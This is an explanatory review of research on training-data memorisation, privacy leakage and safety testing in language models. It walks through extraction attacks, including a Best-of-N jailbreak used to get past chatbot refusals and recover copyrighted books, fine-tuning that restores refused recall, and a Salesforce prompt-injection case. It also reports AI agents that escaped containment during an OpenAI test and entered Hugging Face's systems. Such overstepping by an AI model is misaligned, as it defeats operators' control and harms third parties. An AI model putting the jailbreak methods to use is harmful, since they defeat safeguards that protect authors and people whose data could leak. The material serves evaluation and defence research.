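# Privacy leakage and safety evaluation in large AI models: research questions, methods and open problems

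## What privacy tests and safety tests measure

Large AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on very large collections of examples to produce text, images or computer code. They can leak information about people from their training data or from the documents and conversations that users give them. They can also behave harmfully, for instance by helping a fraudster or breaking into a computer system. Privacy and computer security researchers have developed tests for leaks, and safety researchers have developed tests for harmful behaviour.

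The two groups ask different questions and mostly publish separate results. Even broad surveys of the field treat privacy and safety separately. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, covered privacy. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability and left privacy out.

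### Tokens, training and refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability and "banana" a tiny one. Software then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The software can always pick the most probable token (greedy sampling) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question can produce different answers, some of them only rarely.

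The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. If each of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model generates the full passage about 12% of the time. If each has a probability of 0.5, it does so about once in a million attempts. Small differences per token therefore greatly change how likely a model is to reproduce a particular address or paragraph.

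The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's connection strengths, or weights, when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The resulting base model continues any text it receives but does not consistently answer questions or decline them. It has learned general patterns of language and fact, and has sometimes also stored particular passages word for word.

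Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. A model that learns this too broadly also refuses harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Post-training changes the probabilities of answers, but it does not necessarily delete what the model stored earlier, and it seldom reduces the probability of a harmful answer to zero.

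A product such as ChatGPT combines one or more models with other software, including web search and filters that block some inputs or outputs. A test of the product measures all of these together, so its result can change when the company alters a filter, even if the model stays the same.

### Safety, security and privacy failures

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a platform that runs safety, security and privacy tests on the same models, distinguishes three kinds of failure. A safety failure occurs during intended use, a security failure occurs under attack, and a privacy failure is an inappropriate disclosure of sensitive information.

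If a user asks a chatbot in plain words for an email that will trick people into revealing their bank details, and the chatbot writes it, that is a safety failure. If the chatbot declines, but the user then gets the email by putting the request into a cipher, the model's safeguards have failed under attack. Users and researchers call this kind of attack a jailbreak.

*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes a small privacy experiment in which the journalist Matt Novak asked several chatbots for Novak's own phone number. ChatGPT gave a real number that had been Novak's for many years, and then an old home address. Both apparently came from a PDF of a records request that Novak had sent to a US agency in 2016. Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity declined to give the number. Although the PDF was public, the disclosure still violates privacy under the philosophical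 view called contextual integrity if it breaks the norms of the setting in which Novak first gave the details.

One incident belongs to all three categories. In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The agents escaped containment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also retrieved a small amount of private information. The agents acted harmfully, two companies' defences failed and private data leaked. There was no outside attacker, so the incident fits poorly with definitions of a security failure that require one. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes a more conventional case, in which weaknesses in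 a business software company's agents exposed customer records to outsiders through prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an agent follows instructions contained in text that it should treat only as data.

Researchers disagree about what counts as safety and what counts as security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably, and proposes keeping "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for defence against malicious actors. NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) counts data theft as a security matter. Deniz and colleagues test for jailbreaks under security, whereas a working group at a November 2025 research seminar treated them as a way to bypass safety (Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*). One group's "safety score" may therefore include what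 another's leaves out, so two scores with that label are not necessarily comparable.

### Capability and propensity

Tests also differ in whether they push a model to show what it can do (its capability) or observe what it tends to do (its propensity). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition of capability, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, but it may also fail without having "tried", because the tester asked badly or because training has taught it to decline.

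Novak's experiment measured propensity, which here means how the chatbots responded to Novak's requests, a few of which were insistent. The models behind the four chatbots that refused may still have stored the number, and another prompt might have produced it. ChatGPT's answer does not prove that its model had memorised anything, because the product can search the web.

Measuring a propensity needs different statistics from measuring a capability. In the standard model of a capability test, each item has a difficulty, and the chance of success always rises with the test-taker's ability. A propensity, however, can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, an assistant is dangerous if it has no aversion to risk and useless if it has too much. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives test items a lower and an upper bound and places systems on a scale from −3 to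 +3. The statistical approach comes from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which tried it on four traits, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these traits led to predictable differences in task performance.

Privacy tests and safety tests are both immature. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests cannot, in general, rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A test can prove that a failure is possible by producing one, but finding no failures is much weaker evidence that none can occur.

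### The worst-off record and the average answer

Privacy research usually begins by defining an adversary. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which the adversary tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the adversary a record from the training data (a member) or a fresh record from the same source (a non-member). The adversary may query the model and must then guess whether the record is a member.

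Two rates describe an attack's performance. The true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Overall accuracy can hide important differences between attacks, as Carlini and colleagues show with two hypothetical examples. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but A exposes one user in a thousand, while B is practically useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

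*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) criticizes this practice because even a low false-positive rate can mislead when members are scarce. Suppose that 10,000 of a million candidate records are members, and that an attack has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 1,000 members and 9,900 non-members, so more than nine in ten of the flagged records are non-members. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, the attack flags only 990 non-members, and about half of the flagged records are members.

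*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) takes the concern for the individual further and proposes judging a defence by the individual records it protects least. Privacy researchers can sometimes also prove a bound. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change the outcome of training, restricts membership inference for every possible dataset and target. Defining a record is harder for language models than for a table of patients. According to Günnemann and colleagues, it could be a document, all of one user's data, or a secret that appears in several users' data. A guarantee for single documents may do little to protect a person who appears in hundreds of them.

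Safety evaluators more often sample a model's behaviour. They assemble a set of prompts, collect one or a few answers to each, decide which answers count as failures and report the failure rate. Some evaluations are adversarial, notably red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, but evaluators cannot prove that today's large models have no such inputs.

The same pair of error rates applies to refusals. Refusing a dangerous request is a true positive, and refusing a harmless one is a false positive. If a tester reports only the true positives, a model that refuses too much can look excellent. Deniz and colleagues describe a model that scores 99.3 on safety alignment but refuses one in three harmless requests.

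### Rare failures over many tries

A low failure rate means little without the number of tries. Suppose that each use of a model fails with probability p, independently of every other use. All n uses go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the chance of no failures is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

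The average number of failures in those 1,000 uses is np = 1, which is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one failure. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) equate the two for a model with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million failure rate. Such a model averages one failure a day but has none on about 37% of days.

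The formula also shows that a test without failures proves little. A model that fails 0.3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 queries without a failure. A thousand answers without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below roughly 0.3%, which would still allow nearly 3,000 failures in a million uses. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

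Angell and colleagues measured the effect on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took a single greedy answer to each. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For another small model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Few users would ask the same question 10,000 times, but a large user base or an attacker with a script can.

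The Olmo figures also show why one value of p rarely describes a model. One request out of 313 failed on the greedy answer, while more than four fifths produced nothing harmful in 10,000 draws. Jones and colleagues instead give each query its own probability, so the chance of at least one failure becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This formula also assumes that queries fail independently. In an informal check, the benchmark working group at the November 2025 seminar found that many test items succeeded or failed together, which means a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand unrelated items would.

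Some safety researchers now study rare failures directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), for example, estimates how often ordinary prompts would make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources, a behaviour that average-case tests miss. This brings safety work closer to privacy research, which also focuses on the worst case, although there the worst case is usually a person's record rather than a prompt or an answer.

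### The research questions

Research on privacy leakage and harmful behaviour comes down to five questions.

- What does a model retain from its training data? It may hold a passage word for word, or only enough for a tester to infer that the passage was there.
- What can someone draw out on purpose? Retained text does its damage when a person with ordinary access, or with unusual skill and patience, can recover it.
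- What comes out unasked? In 2026 customers looking for a pharmacy and other businesses received a Spanish engineer's private number from Gemini and ChatGPT, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*. Nobody has established whether the number came from training data or whether the models made it up.
- How do testers find harmful behaviour, and how far can anyone trust a test that finds none?
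- Does improving one property help or harm the other? Training a model to refuse may stop it from reciting a phone number in ordinary use while the number stays in its weights, and a change that protects training data may leave harmful behaviour as it was.

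## How models memorise training text and how it is extracted

Developers train language models to predict text, not to store it. Some storage happens anyway, because for certain passages nothing else improves the prediction.

At each step of pretraining, the training algorithm computes a penalty called the loss, equal to −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. For most text, grammar, common phrases and general facts are enough to keep the loss low. But they give the model little better than a one-in-ten chance of predicting each digit of a stranger's phone number, so the loss on that number can fall further only if the weights encode those particular digits.

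A model has memorised a sequence when it gives the sequence a much higher probability than it would have done without seeing it in training. A high probability alone is not proof of memorisation, because any competent model continues "one, two, three" with "four". The direct way to measure memorisation is to train the model with and without the sequence and compare the loss. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) calls this counterfactual memorisation. Retraining a large model for every passage would take far too much compute, so researchers instead train a few models that each leave out a whole block of data, as the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains.

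### What raises memorisation

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, built a suite of models to separate the causes of memorisation. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained a standard model and a second one with book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions inserted into its training data. They chose the number of copies of each item at random, from 0 to 256, so if a model remembered items with 64 copies better than items with 4, the wording of the items could not be the reason.

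More copies meant more memorisation, but the amount of other text also mattered. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly every task than the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. A password that appears once in a small corpus is at greater risk than one that appears once in a large corpus. Larger models, however, memorised items after fewer copies. Developers often enlarge the corpus and the model together, and the experiment does not show which effect is larger at commercial scale. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times the larger Hubble corpus.

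Memorisation also depends on when the text appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, with the planted text included during only part of training. The finished model had not memorised text that appeared only in the first quarter, but when the text appeared only in the last quarter, more of it could be extracted than when the same copies were spread throughout training. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest placing sensitive data early in training. This advice has limited use, because a developer who can identify sensitive records well enough to schedule them could usually remove them.

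Removing duplicates from the training data also reduces memorisation. Xiong and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on the original data generated ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. In another, memorisation rose more than proportionally with the number of copies of a text, and models seldom memorised text with few copies.

Rarity affects whole passages differently from strings within them. A passage that appears once changes the weights only once, so the model will probably forget it. But a model can predict an unusual string within a passage only by memorising it, because general patterns do not help. Xiong and colleagues report especially strong memorisation of names, web addresses and uncommon phrases in models with large token vocabularies, which often represent such strings as single tokens. They also cite evidence that models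 learn rare content more readily late in training. A book's popularity made little difference in Hubble. The 1-billion-parameter models memorised passages from popular and unpopular books about equally, and the larger models memorised only slightly more from popular books.

A longer prompt extracts more of what a model has memorised because it rules out more alternative continuations. Hubble planted biographies in its models' training data. When a biography appeared only 16 times, an attacker who already knew most of it could infer the missing details with nearly 100% accuracy from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse.

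### Early extraction research

Research on extracting training text from large models grew rapidly with work on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised training examples from GPT-2. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), by Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, measured extraction and showed that it increases with model size, repetition in the training data and prompt length.

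In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the training data could recover gigabytes of it from open models. Existing methods did not work on ChatGPT, which had been post-trained to answer rather than continue text. They therefore devised a divergence attack, a repetitive prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot. It then emitted training data at 150 times its normal rate, so post-training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), largely the same team prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and counted outputs that shared at least 50 tokens with the training data.

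### The prefix attack step by step

The most common test is simpler because the tester already has the text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe its standard form in *Extracting books from production language models*.

1. The tester chooses documents from the training data. A random choice shows how much of the corpus a model will reproduce, while a choice of famous or much-copied texts looks for the worst cases.
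2. The tester cuts a sequence of 100 tokens from each document and splits it into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
3. The model receives the prefix and generates the next 50 tokens, by greedy sampling or by random draws. Testers call this step decoding.
4. The tester compares the output with the true suffix. If every token matches, the attack has extracted the sequence.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can skip the generation. The chance of producing the suffix s₁, s₂, …, s₅₀ in one random attempt is the product

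P(suffix | prefix) = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉).

If a model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.98, its chance of producing the whole passage in a single attempt is 0.98^50, or about 36%. For a model that gives each token 0.90, the chance is 0.90^50, or about 0.5%. Both models have clearly learned the passage, but the first is about seventy times as likely to produce it in a single attempt.

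An attacker can try again. Setting the chance of at least one success in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to 95% and solving for n gives

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p).

The attacker needs about 7 attempts when p is 36% and about 580 when p is 0.5%. Model queries are typically cheap enough that neither number is much of an obstacle.

Greedy sampling would have extracted both passages on the first attempt, because the correct token was always the most probable one. But it can miss a memorised passage. Suppose that 49 tokens of a suffix are certain, and at one other position the correct token has a probability of 0.45 and another token has 0.50. Greedy sampling always picks the wrong token there, so a test with one greedy answer per prefix would record no memorisation, even though random sampling would produce the suffix in 45% of attempts.

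In deployed products, instructions usually precede the prefix, and in retrieval-augmented generation the software also inserts documents that it has looked up. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extra text suppresses memorised passages. For 50,000 passages of web text, they computed the probability that each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters assigned to the next 32 tokens with no added text, with a related document and with an unrelated one. The added documents pushed more passages below the extraction threshold than above it. But passages far from the threshold almost never crossed it, and the added text had less effect as the prefix grew from 32 to 128 tokens. Retrieval can therefore lower a model's overall leakage rate without making the most strongly memorised passages less exposed.

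That study counts a suffix as extractable if its log-probability exceeds −16, which with natural logarithms is a chance of about one in nine million per attempt. At that threshold, an attacker would need about 27 million attempts for a 95% chance of success. Text that a paper reports as "extractable" may therefore be anything from almost certain to very unlikely to be extracted.

### What counts as a match

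Exact match is the easiest criterion to apply and defend, but it rejects a copy that differs by a single comma. This problem grows with length, and Ahmed and colleagues note that strict equality is too demanding for outputs of tens of thousands of tokens, even when nearly every word is right.

K-eidetic memorisation adds the condition that an extractable string must appear in at most k training examples. When k = 1, the model has reproduced text from a single document, which is the case that worries privacy researchers most. The measure requires counting how often the string appears in the training data, which few companies release. It also excludes text with many copies, although leaking a home address that appears on 200 web pages can do as much harm as leaking one that appears on a single page.

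Probabilistic extraction uses the product formula. A sequence is (n, p)-extractable if n attempts produce it at least once with probability at least p. The measure captures passages that greedy sampling misses and shows how many attempts an attack would need. Heavily memorised books may need very few. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes probabilities so concentrated on the stored wording that the output follows it. But the calculation needs token probabilities, which users of commercial chatbots often cannot see, and in its basic form it covers only one exact wording.

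Ahmed and colleagues adapted near-verbatim recall for whole books. Their software finds all runs of words that the output and the book share in the same order. It joins runs that are at most two words apart and discards any result shorter than 20 words. Then it joins runs up to ten words apart and discards anything under 100 words. The score is the number of matching words that remain, divided by the length of the book. This method can detect a copy despite small differences, and a 100-word match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But a perfect copy of an isolated 90-word paragraph scores zero, as does a close paraphrase of a chapter.

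Whether a study finds memorisation can depend on the measure it uses. Wei and colleagues planted Wikipedia passages in training data. For passages planted four times, the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens differed significantly from its loss on unseen passages. What they call k-eidetic memorisation showed no difference until 16 copies. Very short matches can be mistaken for memorisation because they also occur by chance, so they need a threshold calibrated on unseen text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this calibration.

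### Books from production models

Commercial chatbots are harder to test than open models, because they answer prompts instead of continuing them, and filters may block copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States. As a control, they used a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs.

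In the first phase, Ahmed and colleagues gave each model the opening words of a book and asked for an exact continuation. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak called Best-of-N, which sends many randomly garbled versions of the same request until the model complies with one. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts and moved on to the second phase if the model reproduced an unbroken run covering at least 60% of the next words. In that phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book, until it refused, indicated that the book had ended or the query budget ran out.

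These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

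Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of each of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. For one of the thirteen books, *The Duchess War*, all four models failed the first phase. They also failed it for the control novel, which supports the claim that the successful extractions came from memorised text.

The study shows that near-complete extraction was possible for some famous books, but its percentages do not estimate the risk for an ordinary book. Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, was already known to have memorised heavily, and they mainly reported the run with the most extraction. They also tuned the settings separately for each model, and warn against using the results to rank the four models.

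The low scores are equally easy to misread. GPT-4.1's score of 4.0%, about 3,200 words, reflects refusal at least as much as memorisation. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, and Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they restarted the attack at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals.

Newer models have since replaced all four, and the more recent measurements on production models concern code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asked 13 models to write whole software projects from a specification, then measured what share of the overlapping 12-token windows in each result also appeared in the original public project. More than half of the windows in Claude Fable 5's code matched on 30 of 186 tasks, and more than three quarters matched on 13. Claude Opus 5 exceeded half on 25 tasks. Eight of the 13 models did not exceed half on any task, including GPT-5.6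 Sol, whose highest overlap was 14%.

*ReproBAIT* (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild biological AI tools and counted only exact matches of at least 25 tokens as overlap. The highest average overlap across runs for any model and task was 6.3%, from Claude Opus 5.

Overlap in code is weaker evidence of memorisation than a copied book chapter. A detailed specification can lead two programmers to the same solution, 12 tokens is a short stretch of code, and an agent with internet access might find the original. Near-verbatim recall is also measured as a percentage of the book's length, whereas *E2E-SWE* measures overlap as a percentage of the output's length, so a short program copied from one part of a large project can score close to 100%. Claude Fable 5's success rate was about the same on tasks with high overlap as on the rest.

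### Other kinds of attack

The book study combined a jailbreak with repeated requests to continue. Other attacks differ mainly in what the attacker must know or control.

An attacker with no sample of the training data can generate large amounts of text from empty or random prompts, then search it for matches. Xiong and colleagues also describe automated methods, in which a second language model proposes promising prompts or an algorithm directly optimises the prompt's numerical form. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, targeted post-training data. They prompted open models with the markers that structure a chat, which developers introduce in post-training, and many of the outputs were exact or very close copies of post-training examples. To find the close copies, they converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its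 content, and looked for the nearest match. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that someone able to train a chatbot further can use fine-tuning to restore its recall of books it otherwise refuses to recite.

Indirect attacks hide the request for memorised data inside an ordinary task. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models write functions that handle personal data, then asked for test cases. A test case for a contact form needs a name, an email address and a phone number, and a model may reproduce these from its training data. They searched GitHub for each value, reviewed the matches by hand and confirmed an average of 92.6 leaks, up to 2.56 times as many as earlier methods.

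That count is uncertain. A match on GitHub proves that the value is public, but not that the model trained on it. The prompts also contained realistic fragments, some taken from leaks found in earlier runs, so a model could have copied a value from the prompt instead of recalling it. But some real leaks must have gone uncounted because the owners had since deleted the pages that contained them.

### Images and diffusion models

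Image generators also memorise training data. In 2023 Carlini and other researchers recovered training photographs of individual people from models including Stable Diffusion. Testers compare images by measuring visual similarity and choosing a cut-off, rather than requiring an exact match, because two copies of a photograph rarely agree in every pixel. Tests of multimodal models, which handle both images and text, must include both image and text comparisons.

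Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and can fill in several tokens at a time, in any order. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model and a conventional model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data, including emails from the energy company Enron. They then tested both models on 3,000 email addresses, using the 100 tokens before each address as the prefix. With 10,000 attempts per address, the conventional model had at least a 50% chance of producing each of 213 addresses. The diffusion model reached that level for 16 addresses when it filled in one token per step, and for none when it filled in all the blanks at once.

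The number of steps matters because tokens filled in together cannot take account of one another. If a model fills in both halves of an address in the same step, it cannot use the first half to predict the second. However, diffusion offers only limited protection. A larger diffusion model, with 8 billion parameters and far more training, reproduced 9 addresses when it filled in all the tokens in a single step and 179 when it filled in one token per step.

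### What comes out without an attack

All these attacks measure a model's capability to reproduce training text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) also measured propensity, which is how much training text a model reproduces when nobody is trying to extract it. Their framework, PROPME, requires a searchable index of the model's pretraining data, so it works only for models whose data is public. They tested Comma, an English model with 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further on Danish and English; and OLMo 3, which has 32 billion parameters and needs a 52-terabyte index. The study covers four pairs of model and corpus, because they compared DFM Decoder with both its English and its Danish data.

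Each pair went through five settings:

- no prompt at all
- a single common word, such as "The"
- everyday sentences written by volunteers
- sentences from sources that resembled the training data but were not part of it
- a prefix attack with the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training documents

Barmina and colleagues removed any everyday or look-alike sentence that occurred in the training data, since it would have acted as a prefix. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences, 826 appeared in OLMo 3's corpus. The researchers generated 10,000 outputs per setting and checked each against the index.

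To compare ordinary use with attack, they defined a propensity score,

PM = f_p / (f_p + f_c),

where f_p is the amount of reproduction in one of the four ordinary settings and f_c is the amount under the prefix attack. A score of 0.5 means that the model reproduces equally much in both, and a score near 0 means that reproduction appears almost only under attack. For Comma without a prompt, average near-verbatim recall was 0.035, against 0.029 under attack, which gives a score of 0.55. The score is a ratio and conceals the absolute level. A model that reproduces almost nothing in either setting can also score 0.5, so Barmina and colleagues report the underlying amounts as well.

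With natural sentences as prompts, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.20. The share of outputs containing a copied span of 50 tokens or more was 0.4% to 0.9% for everyday sentences, 1.4% to 2.8% for sentences resembling the training data, and 9.0% to 13.6% for the prefix attack.

With no prompt, three of the four pairs reproduced at least as much training text as under the prefix attack. For OLMo 3, 41.4% of unprompted outputs contained a copied span of 50 tokens or more. The exception was DFM Decoder on its English data, because without a prompt it mostly wrote Danish. Most of the copied text was boilerplate. Comma produced software licences, code and web templates; OLMo 3 produced mainly coding exercises; and DFM Decoder produced formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers.

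The product formula helps to explain the pattern. A model without a prompt has to begin a document, and many documents in its training data begin with the same licence or template. Such an opening has a fairly high probability, and after its first few words nearly every further token is close to certain. When the prompt is an everyday sentence that occurs nowhere in the training data, there is no stored continuation. The probability is spread over thousands of plausible continuations, and any one memorised passage gets very little. When a sentence resembling the training data did lead to copying, the copied text was often boilerplate from the same genre, such as an open-access licence notice after an academic sentence. The divergence attack on ChatGPT may work for a related reason. According to Xiong and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues suspected that their repetitive prompt had the same effect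 as the marker that separates training documents.

Boilerplate is mostly harmless, but not all of the copied text was boilerplate. When Barmina and colleagues counted only spans that occur once in the training data, 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs still contained one, compared with 5.1% under attack. The study also found that only 1.0% to 2.2% of the attacked outputs continued the document that the prefix came from. Most of the long copied spans came from other documents, so the usual prefix attack misses them if the tester compares the output only with the expected suffix.

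Further training only slightly reduced copying of the old text. DFM Decoder, which continued Comma's training with 30 billion more tokens, copied a long span of the English data in 11.4% of attacked outputs, down from 13.6% for Comma. A third of its new training mixture came from the same English corpus, so it was still being trained on some of the old text, unlike the Hubble models in which memorisation faded.

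All three are base models, and Barmina and colleagues warn that post-training could make a model more or less likely to reproduce its training data. They also didn't test prompts that name a book, an article or a person without quoting anything, though real users often make such requests.

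## Telling memorised text from predictable text

A model can output a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because the sentence may be easy to guess or the prompt may already contain it. Cooper (2026) gives a simple example in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. A tester types "Repeat after me", followed by the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the chatbot repeats the line. The chatbot only copied its prompt, even though the output matches a book that was almost certainly in the training data.

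A model can produce a person's email address without having memorised it. Given the name Jane Smith and the words "my email is", a model that has learned how people choose addresses may well write janesmith@gmail.com. If that address occurs in the training data, a tester who only looks for matches will record a leak, even if the model guessed it. Memorised and guessed addresses need different remedies. Deleting Smith's record before training would prevent the model from memorising her address, but the model could still guess it.

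### Matches that prove little

The researchers who extracted text from GPT-2 in 2021 knew about the "repeat after me" problem, but they found no simple change to their definition of extraction that solved it, so they disallowed such prompts. Less obvious versions are harder to rule out. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, also with Cooper as first author, examined a method that searches for any prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With a slightly relaxed test of success, the method worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several words from the remark itself.

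A current dispute concerns *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the study that used fine-tuning to restore chatbots' recall of books. GPT-4o first summarised each excerpt of a few hundred words in about half as many words, keeping the order of events. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 expansions of each summary in the author's style. Any run of five or more consecutive words that also appeared somewhere in the book counted towards "coverage", which reached 85% to 90% for some books.

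Cooper objects that five words are too few, since the usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries also contained names, events and distinctive words that the model could use to rebuild short phrases. The study discarded five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but this does not catch phrases the model assembled from words scattered through it. In 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output contained a run of more than 20 words from its excerpt.

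The study did not repeat the procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much coverage arises without memorisation. When it fine-tuned models on synthetic stories instead of real books, it reported "near-zero extraction", although GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4%. Cooper accepts the study's longest runs, of up to about 460 words, as genuine extraction. So fine-tuning does bring out some memorised text, but the coverage figures don't measure how much.

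### The matched comparison

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose a general test that does not depend on banning particular prompts.

1. The tester chooses candidates, which are passages that the model trained on or may have trained on.
2. The tester selects controls in the same way, from the same kind of source and with the same format and length, but from text that the model cannot have seen. For old Wikipedia entries, suitable controls are entries written after the training cutoff.
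3. The tester scores candidates and controls identically, with the same model, type of prompt and decoding method. The score is usually the probability of generating the passage.
4. The tester uses the control scores to set a threshold for a false-positive rate chosen in advance.
5. The tester claims memorisation only for candidates that score above the threshold.

Setting the threshold from the scores of unseen control passages prevents "repeat after me" prompts from producing false evidence of memorisation. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues gave such prompts to OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it repeated 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen passages at the same rate. The high scores of the unseen passages raise the threshold so high that no training passage passes it.

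The threshold comes from a conformal test, a statistical method that judges a score by its rank among comparable scores. For a candidate s and N controls, the conformal p-value is

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

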